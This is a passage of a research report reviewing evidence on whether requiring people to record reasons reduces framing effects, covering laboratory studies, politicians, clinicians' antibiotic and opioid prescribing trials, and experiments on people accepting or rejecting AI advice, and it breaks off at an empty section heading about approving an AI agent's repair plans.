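None of these experiments compares people who learn before reading a frame that they must justify their decision with people who learn this afterwards. Other researchers may have made that comparison, but this report bases its claim about timing and framing on experiments about other biases.

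In Sieck and Yates's experiment, only the people who wrote before choosing seemed to benefit. Similarly, in the 1989 experiment, people who expected a discussion thought in more complex ways only if they wrote before taking a stand. In both cases, knowing about the requirement in advance was not enough. But the lists in Woodhead's experiment made almost no difference on average, so the case for writing first depends heavily on Sieck and Yates's disputed result.

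The claim about late notice applies most easily to framing effects, partly because a request for justification after the choice cannot change how framing affected that choice. It can only affect later behavior, such as whether people change their minds when they see the other description. The evidence on bolstering suggests that people who expect to defend a choice would be less willing to reconsider it.

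The benefits of early notice are much less certain to carry over to framing effects. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* summarises earlier research as showing that accountability reduces a bias only if people know before the task that they will be held accountable, and only if the bias comes from paying too little attention to relevant cues or to how they are deciding. The murder trial and the personality test meet the second condition. The dilution effect does not, and accountability made it larger despite early notice.

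People who see only one frame must work out the missing half themselves, since the page contains no evidence for them to overlook. Telling them early that they must justify their choice may therefore not help there either. The effect of telling them after they read the problem but before they choose is even harder to predict. In the personality task, telling people at that point was too late, but people can reread a short problem that stays in view.

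An experiment could test all three moments with six groups. One third of the participants would learn before reading that they must justify their choice, one third would learn this after reading but before choosing, and one third would choose without being told. Half of each third would see the gain frame and half the loss frame. After choosing, the last third would see the complete description and could change their answers, but half of them would first learn that they must justify their original choice. If late notice causes bolstering, that half should change their answers less often. If the framing effect is a typical 24 points, detecting whether early notice halves it would take about 525 people per group, or 3,150 in all.

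## Evidence from officials, professionals and workplaces

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers who answered, at most, to a researcher or a stranger. Officials and professionals answer to the same people for years and learn what those people accept as a good reason. They also have more practice at the decisions they must defend. These differences could make accountability more useful at work than in the laboratory, or they could make it easier for people to justify their decisions without thinking.

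### Politicians and their voters

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified version of the disease problem to 440 serving local politicians across the United States. The gain and loss frames strongly affected how willing the politicians were to gamble. Some were also reminded that the decision was public and could matter at the next election. The reminder made politicians more willing to gamble, but only if they wanted to run again.

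That finding concerns how much risk these politicians took overall, not how much their choices differed between frames, so it isn't evidence that accountability made them less or more susceptible to the wording.

The reminder affected only politicians who wanted another term, which makes sense because voters cannot remove someone who is already leaving. But researchers cannot randomly assign politicians to want re-election, and those who want it may differ from the others in age, ambition or taste for risk.

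*Non-Representative Representatives*, a study of national politicians, used the original disease problem. According to its supporting materials, 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel answered it, as did 1,557 citizens of the same countries. Each person saw one frame, in a version with either low or high accountability. The table gives the estimated percentage who chose the gamble.

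| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Low accountability | High accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41 | 80 | 60 | 54 |
| Citizens | 36 | 71 | 54 | 53 |

The framing effect was 39 points among the politicians and 35 among the citizens, so experience of public decisions did not visibly protect the politicians. Accountability had no significant overall effect on either group. Among the politicians, it seemed to reduce gambling by 20 points in Belgium and increase it by 16 in Canada, but there were only 82 Belgians and 43 Canadians, so both figures could easily be due to chance.

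The regression models in the supporting materials estimate the effects of frame and accountability separately, with no term for their interaction, so they do not show whether accountability changed the framing effect. With 154 politicians, an estimate of that change would have a margin of error of about 28 points. For the citizens, the margin would be about 9 points if they were evenly divided among the four versions, and the experiment would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting a halving of their framing effect. This makes the experiment potentially more informative than any of the laboratory experiments on justification and framing described earlier.

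The experiment's main weakness is how it varies accountability. The wording is in the online appendix to *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019), a paper that appears to use most of the same politicians. In the Canadian high-accountability version, the disease threatens Canada and the reader sits on the health committee that will vote on the programmes. In the low-accountability version, it threatens Germany and the reader has no role. Neither version requires the reader to give reasons or mentions voters, and the two also differ in whose lives are at stake. The experiment therefore tests responsibility for one's own country at least as much as having to answer for a decision.

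In a second experiment, the same team made the public pressure more explicit. They asked 382 members of parliament and 4,415 citizens whether to put another $100 million into a loan programme that had returned less than officials had promised. In the accountable version, participants read that an election was a month away and reporters were asking for their position. Support was slightly lower in that version, at 81% against 86% among the politicians and 70% against 72% among the citizens, but only the citizens' difference was statistically significant. Public pressure did not increase support for the programme, but participants had not chosen it themselves and so had no earlier decision to justify.

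### Choosing for clients and colleagues

Professionals often decide for someone who may later ask why. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) used four experiments with 1,337 Norwegians to test whether choosing for another person changes the framing effect. In the first three, participants faced problems from their own work. Financial advisers at a trade union chose between pension investments, and people at a local authority and a hospital, most of them in leadership roles, chose how to handle layoffs. In the fourth, a mixed group of employees and leaders considered a salary negotiation.

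Half the participants in each experiment chose for themselves, and half chose for a client or colleague. Everyone saw both frames in random order and rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky option).

| Participants | Number | Average rating, gain frame | Average rating, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 271 | 3.16 | 3.48 |
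| Local authority staff | 237 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Hospital staff | 239 | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| Mixed employees and leaders | 590 | 3.28 | 3.61 |

The loss frame made people more willing to take risks in all four experiments, but only by between 0.15 and 0.2 standard deviations, compared with the usual 0.5 or 0.6. Everyone answered the same problem twice in quick succession, and many may have recognised it and repeated their first answer, so these small shifts do not show that professionals resist framing better than students do. Mayiwar cites earlier research in which financial planners and public managers were susceptible to framing, and a 2014 study in which intelligence agents showed larger biases than college students.

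Choosing for someone else did not significantly change the framing effect in any of the main analyses. Mayiwar acknowledges that the experiments were too small to detect a weakening of the effect, as opposed to a complete reversal. A Bayesian analysis seemed to give strong evidence that the effect did not change. But the same analysis gave some evidence against any framing effect in three of the four experiments, where the main tests had found one, so it deserves little weight.

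The financial advisers who chose for a client reported relying less on intuition than those who chose for themselves (5.01 against 5.74 on a nine-point scale). If less intuitive thinking weakened framing, their choices should have depended less on the wording. A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests instead that the frames moved ratings by about 0.6 points among advisers choosing for clients and by 0.1 among those choosing for themselves. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but it does not support the idea that responsibility for a client protects an adviser from framing.

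Nobody in these experiments had to explain a choice to the client or colleague, so the experiments test responsibility without accountability. Mayiwar also points to a reason why adding an audience might not help. In 2022, Dorison and Heller found that people trust decision-makers more, and think them better leaders, when their choices respond to gain and loss framing. A manager who expects to be judged by such people would have a reason to gamble when a problem is framed as losses and play safe when it is framed as gains.

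### What one's own department will accept

Colleagues in the same organisation can have different audiences. Brown's 1999 experiment with advertising staff, *Do the Right Thing*, shows how this affects professional judgment. Staff from several agencies first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data on each one and predicted how much consumers would like it. Brown varied how useful the data were and whether the staff expected to have to justify their predictions.

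Account managers and researchers, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers, gave the research more weight when they were accountable. Creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Each group moved towards the style of reasoning its own department respects, which Brown calls "policy bolstering". Accountability therefore made colleagues differ more in how much weight they gave the same evidence, and could make it harder for them to agree.

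Accountable staff paid close attention to the research and, when the research was a poor guide, rightly relied more on their own judgment. But accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not they were accurate. Sieck and Yates found a similar rise in confidence when students wrote memos to themselves.

Brown did not vary how options were framed, so any conclusion about framing is an inference. A department may habitually describe its work in one way. In a hospital, for example, the safety team might count deaths and the finance team might count savings. Someone who answers to the safety team might translate any proposal into deaths before judging it. The proposal's wording would then matter less, but only because the department's usual frame had replaced it. Two departments could each judge differently worded versions of a proposal consistently and still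 disagree with each other because their usual frames differ.

### Judging the reasons or the results

Patil and colleagues report that process accountability has mostly worked better than outcome accountability in laboratory experiments. People held accountable for their process have judged probabilities more realistically and searched for information more thoroughly. Psychologists have suggested that people who answer only for results are under more stress and receive no guidance on how to do better. But the advantage depends on the task. In a 2011 experiment by de Langhe and colleagues, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required judging a pattern as a whole.

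Patil and colleagues doubt that these comparisons were fair. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. Those who answered for outcomes often had no such conversation, or received only a bonus for good results. The process groups may have done better partly because the researchers treated them with more respect. The laboratory's vague standards may also have helped these groups, since employees who know the approved procedure can follow it even if it is poor.

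Chang and colleagues compared the two systems in a setting closer to professional work. After a 90-minute course on forecasting methods, 1,850 volunteers, most of them graduates, spent ten months estimating the chances of political and economic events such as a North Korean missile test. They could answer up to 137 questions, revise their estimates and write down their reasons. The researchers judged some people only on accuracy, some only on process, and some equally on both.

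Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied what the course taught. This system, with its trained readers, monthly scores and examples of good work, is much more elaborate than a form with a space for reasons.

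The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all possible answers and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The table gives the score of each group's averaged forecasts and how often a reader revised a forecast after seeing one of the group's written explanations.

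| Judged on | Brier score of averaged forecasts | Explanations that led a reader to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |

People judged on their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations but made less accurate forecasts. The difference in accuracy was small for individuals, about 0.02 on the Brier scale, and grew over the season as people judged on accuracy learned from their results. Whichever of the three groups had written the explanation, readers who revised a forecast usually improved it, and by about the same amount on average. A supervisor may therefore learn something useful from good reasons, but cannot assume that the people who write the most convincing ones also make the best decisions.

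A separate comparison found that forecasters held accountable for accuracy did much better than a group with no accountability (0.28 against 0.41, where lower is better). Chang and colleagues caution that these groups were not well matched. The second group also received no feedback on its forecasts, and that alone could have made it less accurate.

Outcome accountability worked here because people made many forecasts and soon found out whether they were right. It seems unlikely to remove the usual kind of framing effect. In the disease problem, the certain option and the gamble save the same number of people on average, so someone who always follows the frame does no worse on average than someone who ignores it. People can learn from results to resist a frame only when one option is better and the wording leads them to choose the other.

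### Doctors who must explain a prescription

The closest field test of a rule requiring people to record their reasons comes from American primary care. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and other infections that the drugs do not affect. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) tested three ways to reduce this, with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions for 18 months.

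The first intervention, accountable justification, prompted clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections to type a reason in a free-text box, which became part of the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record included a note that there was no justification. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to write anything. The second intervention suggested other treatments on screen. In the third, peer comparison, clinicians received monthly emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. All clinicians, including controls, received education about the prescribing guidelines.

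A follow-up study tracked the same practices for a year after the interventions ended. The table shows the percentage of visits for these infections at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic.

| | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| Accountable justification | 23.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

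Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the practices with the justification prompt and by 11 in the control practices, so the prompt accounts for a fall of about 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 9). That is a large effect for a text box, since the prescribing rate ended at less than half that of the controls. But most of the fall would have happened without the prompt, perhaps because of the education or because clinicians knew that researchers were watching.

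Most of the benefit disappeared after the prompt was removed. The year of follow-up covered 7,489 visits, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Infection Control Today, 2017) also reports that inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices. The gap between the justification and control practices shrank from about 8 points to less than 2, while peer comparison kept more of its advantage. Having to write a reason seems to have worked as a reminder or a small extra effort at the moment of ordering, since 18 months of it did not give clinicians a lasting habit of prescribing less.

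The trial is good evidence that having to record a reason can change what professionals do when they know the right answer. It meets Simonson and Nye's condition that people can foresee which choice others will approve of, because the guidelines are clear that antibiotics do not help with these infections. A doctor who has to type a reason for prescribing one may not find a respectable reason to give. The disease problem is different, because someone who reads one frame of it has a respectable reason for either choice. Meeker and colleagues also did not vary how the records described the patients or the treatments, so the trial cannot show whether the prompt would have made prescribing depend less on wording.

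The prompt was also one-sided, unlike the instructions in the framing experiments. Clinicians had to justify prescribing an antibiotic but not withholding one, so they could avoid the work and the scrutiny by choosing the approved option. If the disease problem required reasons only from people who chose the gamble, fewer people would gamble in either frame, but the gap between the frames might not change. So a fall in risky decisions after an organisation introduces such a rule would not be evidence that people had become less sensitive to framing.

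### Later trials of the same idea

Other medical trials suggest that the antibiotic prompt's effect is not easy to reproduce. In a smaller pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for infections that antibiotics cannot treat fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. None of the interventions was significantly associated with that fall. The rate fell so far overall that the justification prompt had little room to lower it further.

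*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) adapted the prompt for opioid painkillers. The trial covered 48 practices in Pennsylvania and Utah and 22,616 patients who had a new pain problem and had not taken opioids in the past year. When a clinician ordered an opioid for one of these patients, an alert showed a short guideline. In half of the practices, clinicians also had to write a justification that would be visible in the patient's record. Some practices also received emails comparing clinicians with their peers.

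| | Patients prescribed an opioid |
|---|---|
| Guideline only | 4.2% |
| Guideline and justification | 3.6% |
| Guideline and peer comparison | 2.6% |
| All three | 1.9% |

After adjustment for differences between practices, the justification requirement reduced the odds of a prescription by an estimated 26%, but the uncertainty ranged from a reduction of more than half to an increase of 18%. Kraemer and colleagues had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20%, but the actual rate was 3%, which made the trial less sensitive than they intended. Their prompt was also gentler than the one for antibiotics. At the request of the groups that oversaw the computer systems, no note appeared in the record when a clinician gave no reason.

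Practices that received peer comparison had 40% lower odds in this trial, a significant difference, but their odds were already 40% lower in the months before the first email went out. The practices may have differed from the start, and Kraemer and colleagues could not obtain reliable earlier data to check.

The alert appeared only after clinicians had ordered the opioid, when many had presumably made up their minds and perhaps told the patient. Across all four groups, clinicians who saw the alert went ahead with the drug in 394 of 447 cases (88%). In the laboratory, people who have already taken a stand tend to defend it. But a clinician who has seen the prompt before knows it will come and can take it into account while still deciding. A rule that people know well may therefore give them early notice even if the form itself appears late.

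Such prompts have had mixed results overall. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a systematic review of 54 randomised trials in primary care, found that various prompts made clinicians' notes more complete and accurate but had less consistent effects on other aspects of care and on patients' health. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts, meant to reduce unnecessary diabetes medication, that showed modest promise in a pilot but had no effect in a trial across a large health system.

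Researchers are now trying to request justifications more selectively. The 2026 protocol for *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial that asks clinicians for a justification only when a patient is at elevated risk of an overdose and the clinician is starting an opioid, ordering a high dose or combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. Fewer requests might make clinicians take each one more seriously.

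## Experiments on accountability and reason-giving when people use AI advice

The clinicians in those trials had to defend orders they had chosen themselves, whereas an approver judges a machine's recommendation. The usual worry is that people accept too many of these recommendations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both terms describe behavior, not feelings. Someone who distrusts a system but accepts its wrong answer to save time has still over-relied on it.

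### Automated aids before modern AI

Research on this question began with simulated flying. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a task in which students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to press a button. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did. They could make an omission error by missing an event that the aid failed to announce, or a commission error by following an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. In one experiment, students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors in six opportunities.

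In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This fits Simonson and Nye's theory, because the right answer was on the screen, where students who expected questions about accuracy could check it.

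Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had trained pilots fly airline-type cockpit scenarios and made some of them accountable. This assigned accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Pilots also answer for safety every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

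Simply telling people to check an aid's instructions did not detectably reduce errors either. Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training. Those who learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions averaged 3.84 commission errors out of six, and those who learned that they *must* verify them averaged 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who also learned about omission and commission errors averaged 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did working in pairs. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

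A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friendly from enemy forces. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The result is in the same direction as that of the 2000 experiment, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how much accountability changed the difference.

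### Making people think before they accept

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested design features called cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before accepting a recommendation. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), people who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation relied on it less when it was wrong, but they preferred and trusted the designs that did not make them decide first.

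Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and selectively showing it reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected correct advice more often. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively. They classed the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six.

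In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six ways to support decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus one form of support. Some saw explanations, the AI's confidence or a chart of past performance. Others answered AI-generated reflective questions or gave feedback by entering their own confidence.

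The published counts pool all six groups and show how answers changed after people saw the AI's suggestion.

| | Right before AI advice | Right after AI advice | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct (1,674 answers) | 71% | 80% | 62 | 200 |
| AI incorrect (486 answers) | 42% | 26% | 94 | 19 |

When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time (94 of 203). These counts combine all the groups, so they don't show whether people who answered reflective questions followed wrong advice less often than the rest. Neither the reflective questions nor the feedback prompts significantly improved accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence did. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement, so it is weak evidence that prompting reflection is useless.

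### Written reasons for each decision

The most direct test of a justification requirement comes from a data science course at an American university. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal, which GPT-4.1 then reviewed. Each student received eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another proposed an irrelevant data source, a third interpreted possible results illogically, and the fourth recommended placing the main hypothesis after a long background section, which does not suit a proposal.

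The main comparison involved 129 students. All had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | No reasons (65 students) | Written reasons (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
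| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to write reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions but no fewer sound ones. Tao and colleagues found a highly significant interaction between this requirement and the quality of the suggestion. Acceptance fell for each of the four kinds of flaw. Students who did not accept every suggestion took about 37 seconds per suggestion when they had to write reasons and 15 when they did not.

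Two features of the design make the result more convincing. Students had to justify rejecting a suggestion as well as accepting it, so they could not avoid giving a reason by saying no, as doctors could with the antibiotic prompt. The survey was also anonymous, so when the class discussed the suggestions afterwards, nobody could trace a reason to the student who wrote it. The benefit therefore did not depend on being questioned by a supervisor.

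The effect may have come from the extra time rather than from writing reasons, since Tao and colleagues had no group that spent as long on the suggestions without giving reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir raised the same problem with Sieck and Yates's memos. In addition, half of the suggestions were bad, and each student did the exercise only once. An approver who sees a hundred sound plans for every bad one might soon write the same few words each time.

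Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding". Others relied on a general rule, such as that more evidence is always good, without asking whether this evidence suited their proposal. Students mostly identified the mistake when they rejected the illogical interpretation, but often just called the change unnecessary when they rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure. Some repeated the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. One of the researchers, who knew where the flaws were, sorted most of these reasons, and colleagues questioned that researcher's interpretations.

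### Why both acceptance rates matter

People may accept less bad advice simply because they have become harder to persuade. A simple check is to subtract the acceptance rate for incorrect advice from the rate for correct advice. Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin scores zero.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why experiments need to measure acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately. It compared ways of presenting AI advice in an interface and did not ask participants for reasons. People accepted correct advice more often with the richest presentation than with the simplest, which on its own would look like an improvement, but they also accepted incorrect advice more often, by almost as much.

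| | Accepted correct advice | Accepted incorrect advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, simplest interface | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richest interface | 77% | 65% | 13 points |
| Tao and colleagues, no reasons | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Tao and colleagues, written reasons | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

The richer interface made people more likely to agree with the AI's advice, whereas written reasons made students better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The tasks differ too much to compare scores between the two experiments, but the change within each is clear.

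### Questions about an AI system's plan

Few experiments have people review a plan before looking at the work based on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI-generated plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

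Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then chose a step and stated what the AI must have assumed in order to include it, by picking from a list or using their own words. A second group identified the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

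Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and participants did not find it more demanding. Doing both exercises seemed to add nothing and may have been harmful. But participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so approvers' preferences would be a poor basis for choosing an exercise.

The question about assumptions helped even though participants had already committed to a rating, which matters for the argument about bolstering. However, they did not have to defend that rating to anyone, and the question was about the AI's reasoning rather than their own. On a form, "Why did you approve this?" invites people to defend their approval, while "What does this plan take for granted?" directs their attention to the plan.

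Even the control group in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment wrote feedback and could earn a bonus if it was good, so the experiment did not compare giving reasons with giving none. It is also not a strong test of whether such questions make people reject sound plans, because only two of the plans had no planted error, and one of those was in a deliberately easy warm-up task.

### Answering for results

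Paying people for correct answers resembles outcome accountability, although nobody asks them to explain their answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Half could earn a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Either the bonus or the feedback could have caused the improvement, since the same people received both. They still accepted most of the faulty advice.

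*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people over-rely on AI partly because organisations and researchers set up AI-assisted decisions with misaligned incentives. Someone who earns the same whether or not they check the advice has little reason to spend time checking it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure from higher stakes could improve or worsen people's use of AI advice, depending on the conditions, and that explanations of the advice sometimes offset the harm.

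Most of these experiments change several things at once, and "accountability" can cover all of them. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered a plan to separate three: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. They will measure the weight people give to advice, which researchers usually calculate as

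weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In April 2026, before collecting any data, Dharanikota and Ilango registered a plan to measure how much weight people give to AI forecasts. Someone who first forecasts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's figure, which is a weight of 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how good the advice was, so the plan also includes the accuracy of the forecasts.

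### Rejecting bad advice while still following its wording

Tao and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence in this field that having to give reasons improves decisions about AI advice. But it does not show that giving reasons reduces framing effects, because people can reject more bad advice and still change their decisions when the same advice is reworded.

Suppose approvers judge sound and flawed plans, each described in a gain frame or a loss frame. For example, a plan to move a database might "keep 950 of 1,000 records" or "lose 50 of 1,000 records". The acceptance rates below are invented, but they average to the rates Tao and colleagues found if both frames are equally common.

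| | Sound plan, gain frame | Sound plan, loss frame | Flawed plan, gain frame | Flawed plan, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 91% | 71% | 75% | 55% |
| Written reasons | 96% | 76% | 51% | 31% |

When approvers have to write reasons, they become much better at spotting flaws, and their acceptance of flawed plans falls from 65% to 41%. They remain just as sensitive to wording, with a framing effect of 20 points in every pair.

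An approver can also show no framing effect and still decide badly. Someone who accepts every plan gives the same answer however the plan is described, but accepts every flawed plan. General caution can also shrink the gap between frames without making anyone less sensitive to wording. If only 10% of people accept a plan in the gain frame, the loss frame can lower that figure by at most 10 percentage points. Anyone testing whether giving reasons protects against framing therefore needs plans of known quality and acceptance rates well away from 0% and 100%.

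The two problems also differ in whether closer checking can reveal a mistake. Tao and colleagues planted mistakes that a careful student could find, and students explained their rejections best when the mistake was one of logic. A single frame of the disease problem contains no such mistake, so Simonson and Nye's theory predicts that having to justify a choice will do little to reduce the framing effect.

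Over-reliance and framing do overlap when attractive wording helps a bad plan win approval. Requiring a justification could limit this harm, since a reader who finds the flaw may reject the plan however it is worded, even if approval of sound but risky plans still depended on the frame. Some of the students' reasons suggest that this protection would be incomplete. Those who accepted the unsuitable structure often repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion, such as better flow and readability, without asking whether it suited a proposal. They took their reasons from the text in front of them, as people did in Milch and colleagues' study of the disease problem.

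None of the AI experiments described here varies both the wording of the advice and whether people must justify accepting it. Tao and colleagues' design would need only a small change to do this. Each suggestion would have two equivalent versions, and each student would see one at random. Detecting a halving of a typical framing effect would take about 2,100 independent decisions, or roughly 260 students making eight decisions each, which is twice as many students as in the main comparison. The true number could be higher or lower because each student's decisions are related.

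### When an AI writes the reasons

An approver who must supply a reason can ask an AI for one. Of the 129 students in Tao and colleagues' main comparison, 59 said they had used AI while drafting their proposals, so people may well use it to justify their decisions too. None of these experiments tests what happens when people use AI to write their justifications.

Research on AI-written explanations offers some indirect evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could click to open the documents behind the verdict. They used these documents less often when the system also gave a plain-language explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or wrong. A ready-made justification could likewise make an approver less likely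 to check the evidence, because it would give them a plausible reason to record before they had looked at anything else.

How much this matters probably depends on how easy the reason is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An AI-written reason that points to a particular line in a plan might be easy enough to check, but one that praises the plan's efficiency would not be. If the AI drew on the plan's own description, that praise would probably also repeat the frame.

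An experiment could compare approvers who give no reasons, approvers who write their own, and approvers who edit an AI's draft. If the students improved because they had to work out a reason, approvers who edit a draft should accept about as many flawed suggestions as those who give no reasons, while leaving a much more convincing record.

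## What a rule to record reasons would do for the approval of AI plans

People can write a convincing justification without help from an AI, because each frame supplies a reason that sounds good on its own. Suppose a failing disk has damaged a company's database of 600 customer accounts. An AI agent proposes two ways to repair it, and an approver must choose one before the agent acts.

### One repair, two proposals

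The agent could describe its plans in terms of the accounts the company keeps or the accounts it loses. The table shows both versions, the usual choice in each frame, and a reason an approver might record for that choice.

| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Keeps 200 accounts | Loses 400 accounts |
| Plan B | 1/3 chance of keeping all 600, 2/3 chance of keeping none | 1/3 chance of losing none, 2/3 chance of losing all 600 |
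| Usual choice | Plan A | Plan B |
| Recorded reason | "Plan A guarantees that 200 customers keep their accounts. Plan B would probably leave us with none, and I can't justify that risk." | "Plan A makes the loss of 400 accounts certain. Plan B is the only plan that could save every customer, so we should try it." |

A reviewer who sees only the gain frame will find nothing wrong with the first reason. The numbers are right, Plan B probably would leave the company with no accounts, and avoiding that risk is sensible. The second reason will seem just as sound to a reviewer who sees only the loss frame. Both plans keep 200 accounts on average, so neither approver has made an arithmetic mistake. But the approver who read "keeps" might have chosen the other plan, and recorded the other reason, if the agent had written "loses". The company could discover this only by giving different approvers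 different wordings and comparing their choices.

Real explanations are often this one-sided. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, gave students eight problems about threatened lives or property and asked them to state a reason for every choice. Among the 160 students who read the problems in their ordinary form, only 19% of reasons mentioned the side of the outcome that the problem left out, such as the people who would die if 200 were saved. These students chose the certain option 64% of the time in the gain frame and 36% of the time in the loss frame. Because everyone gave reasons, the experiment cannot show whether giving them reduced the framing effect, but an effect of 28 percentage points remained.

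### What approvers have to record now

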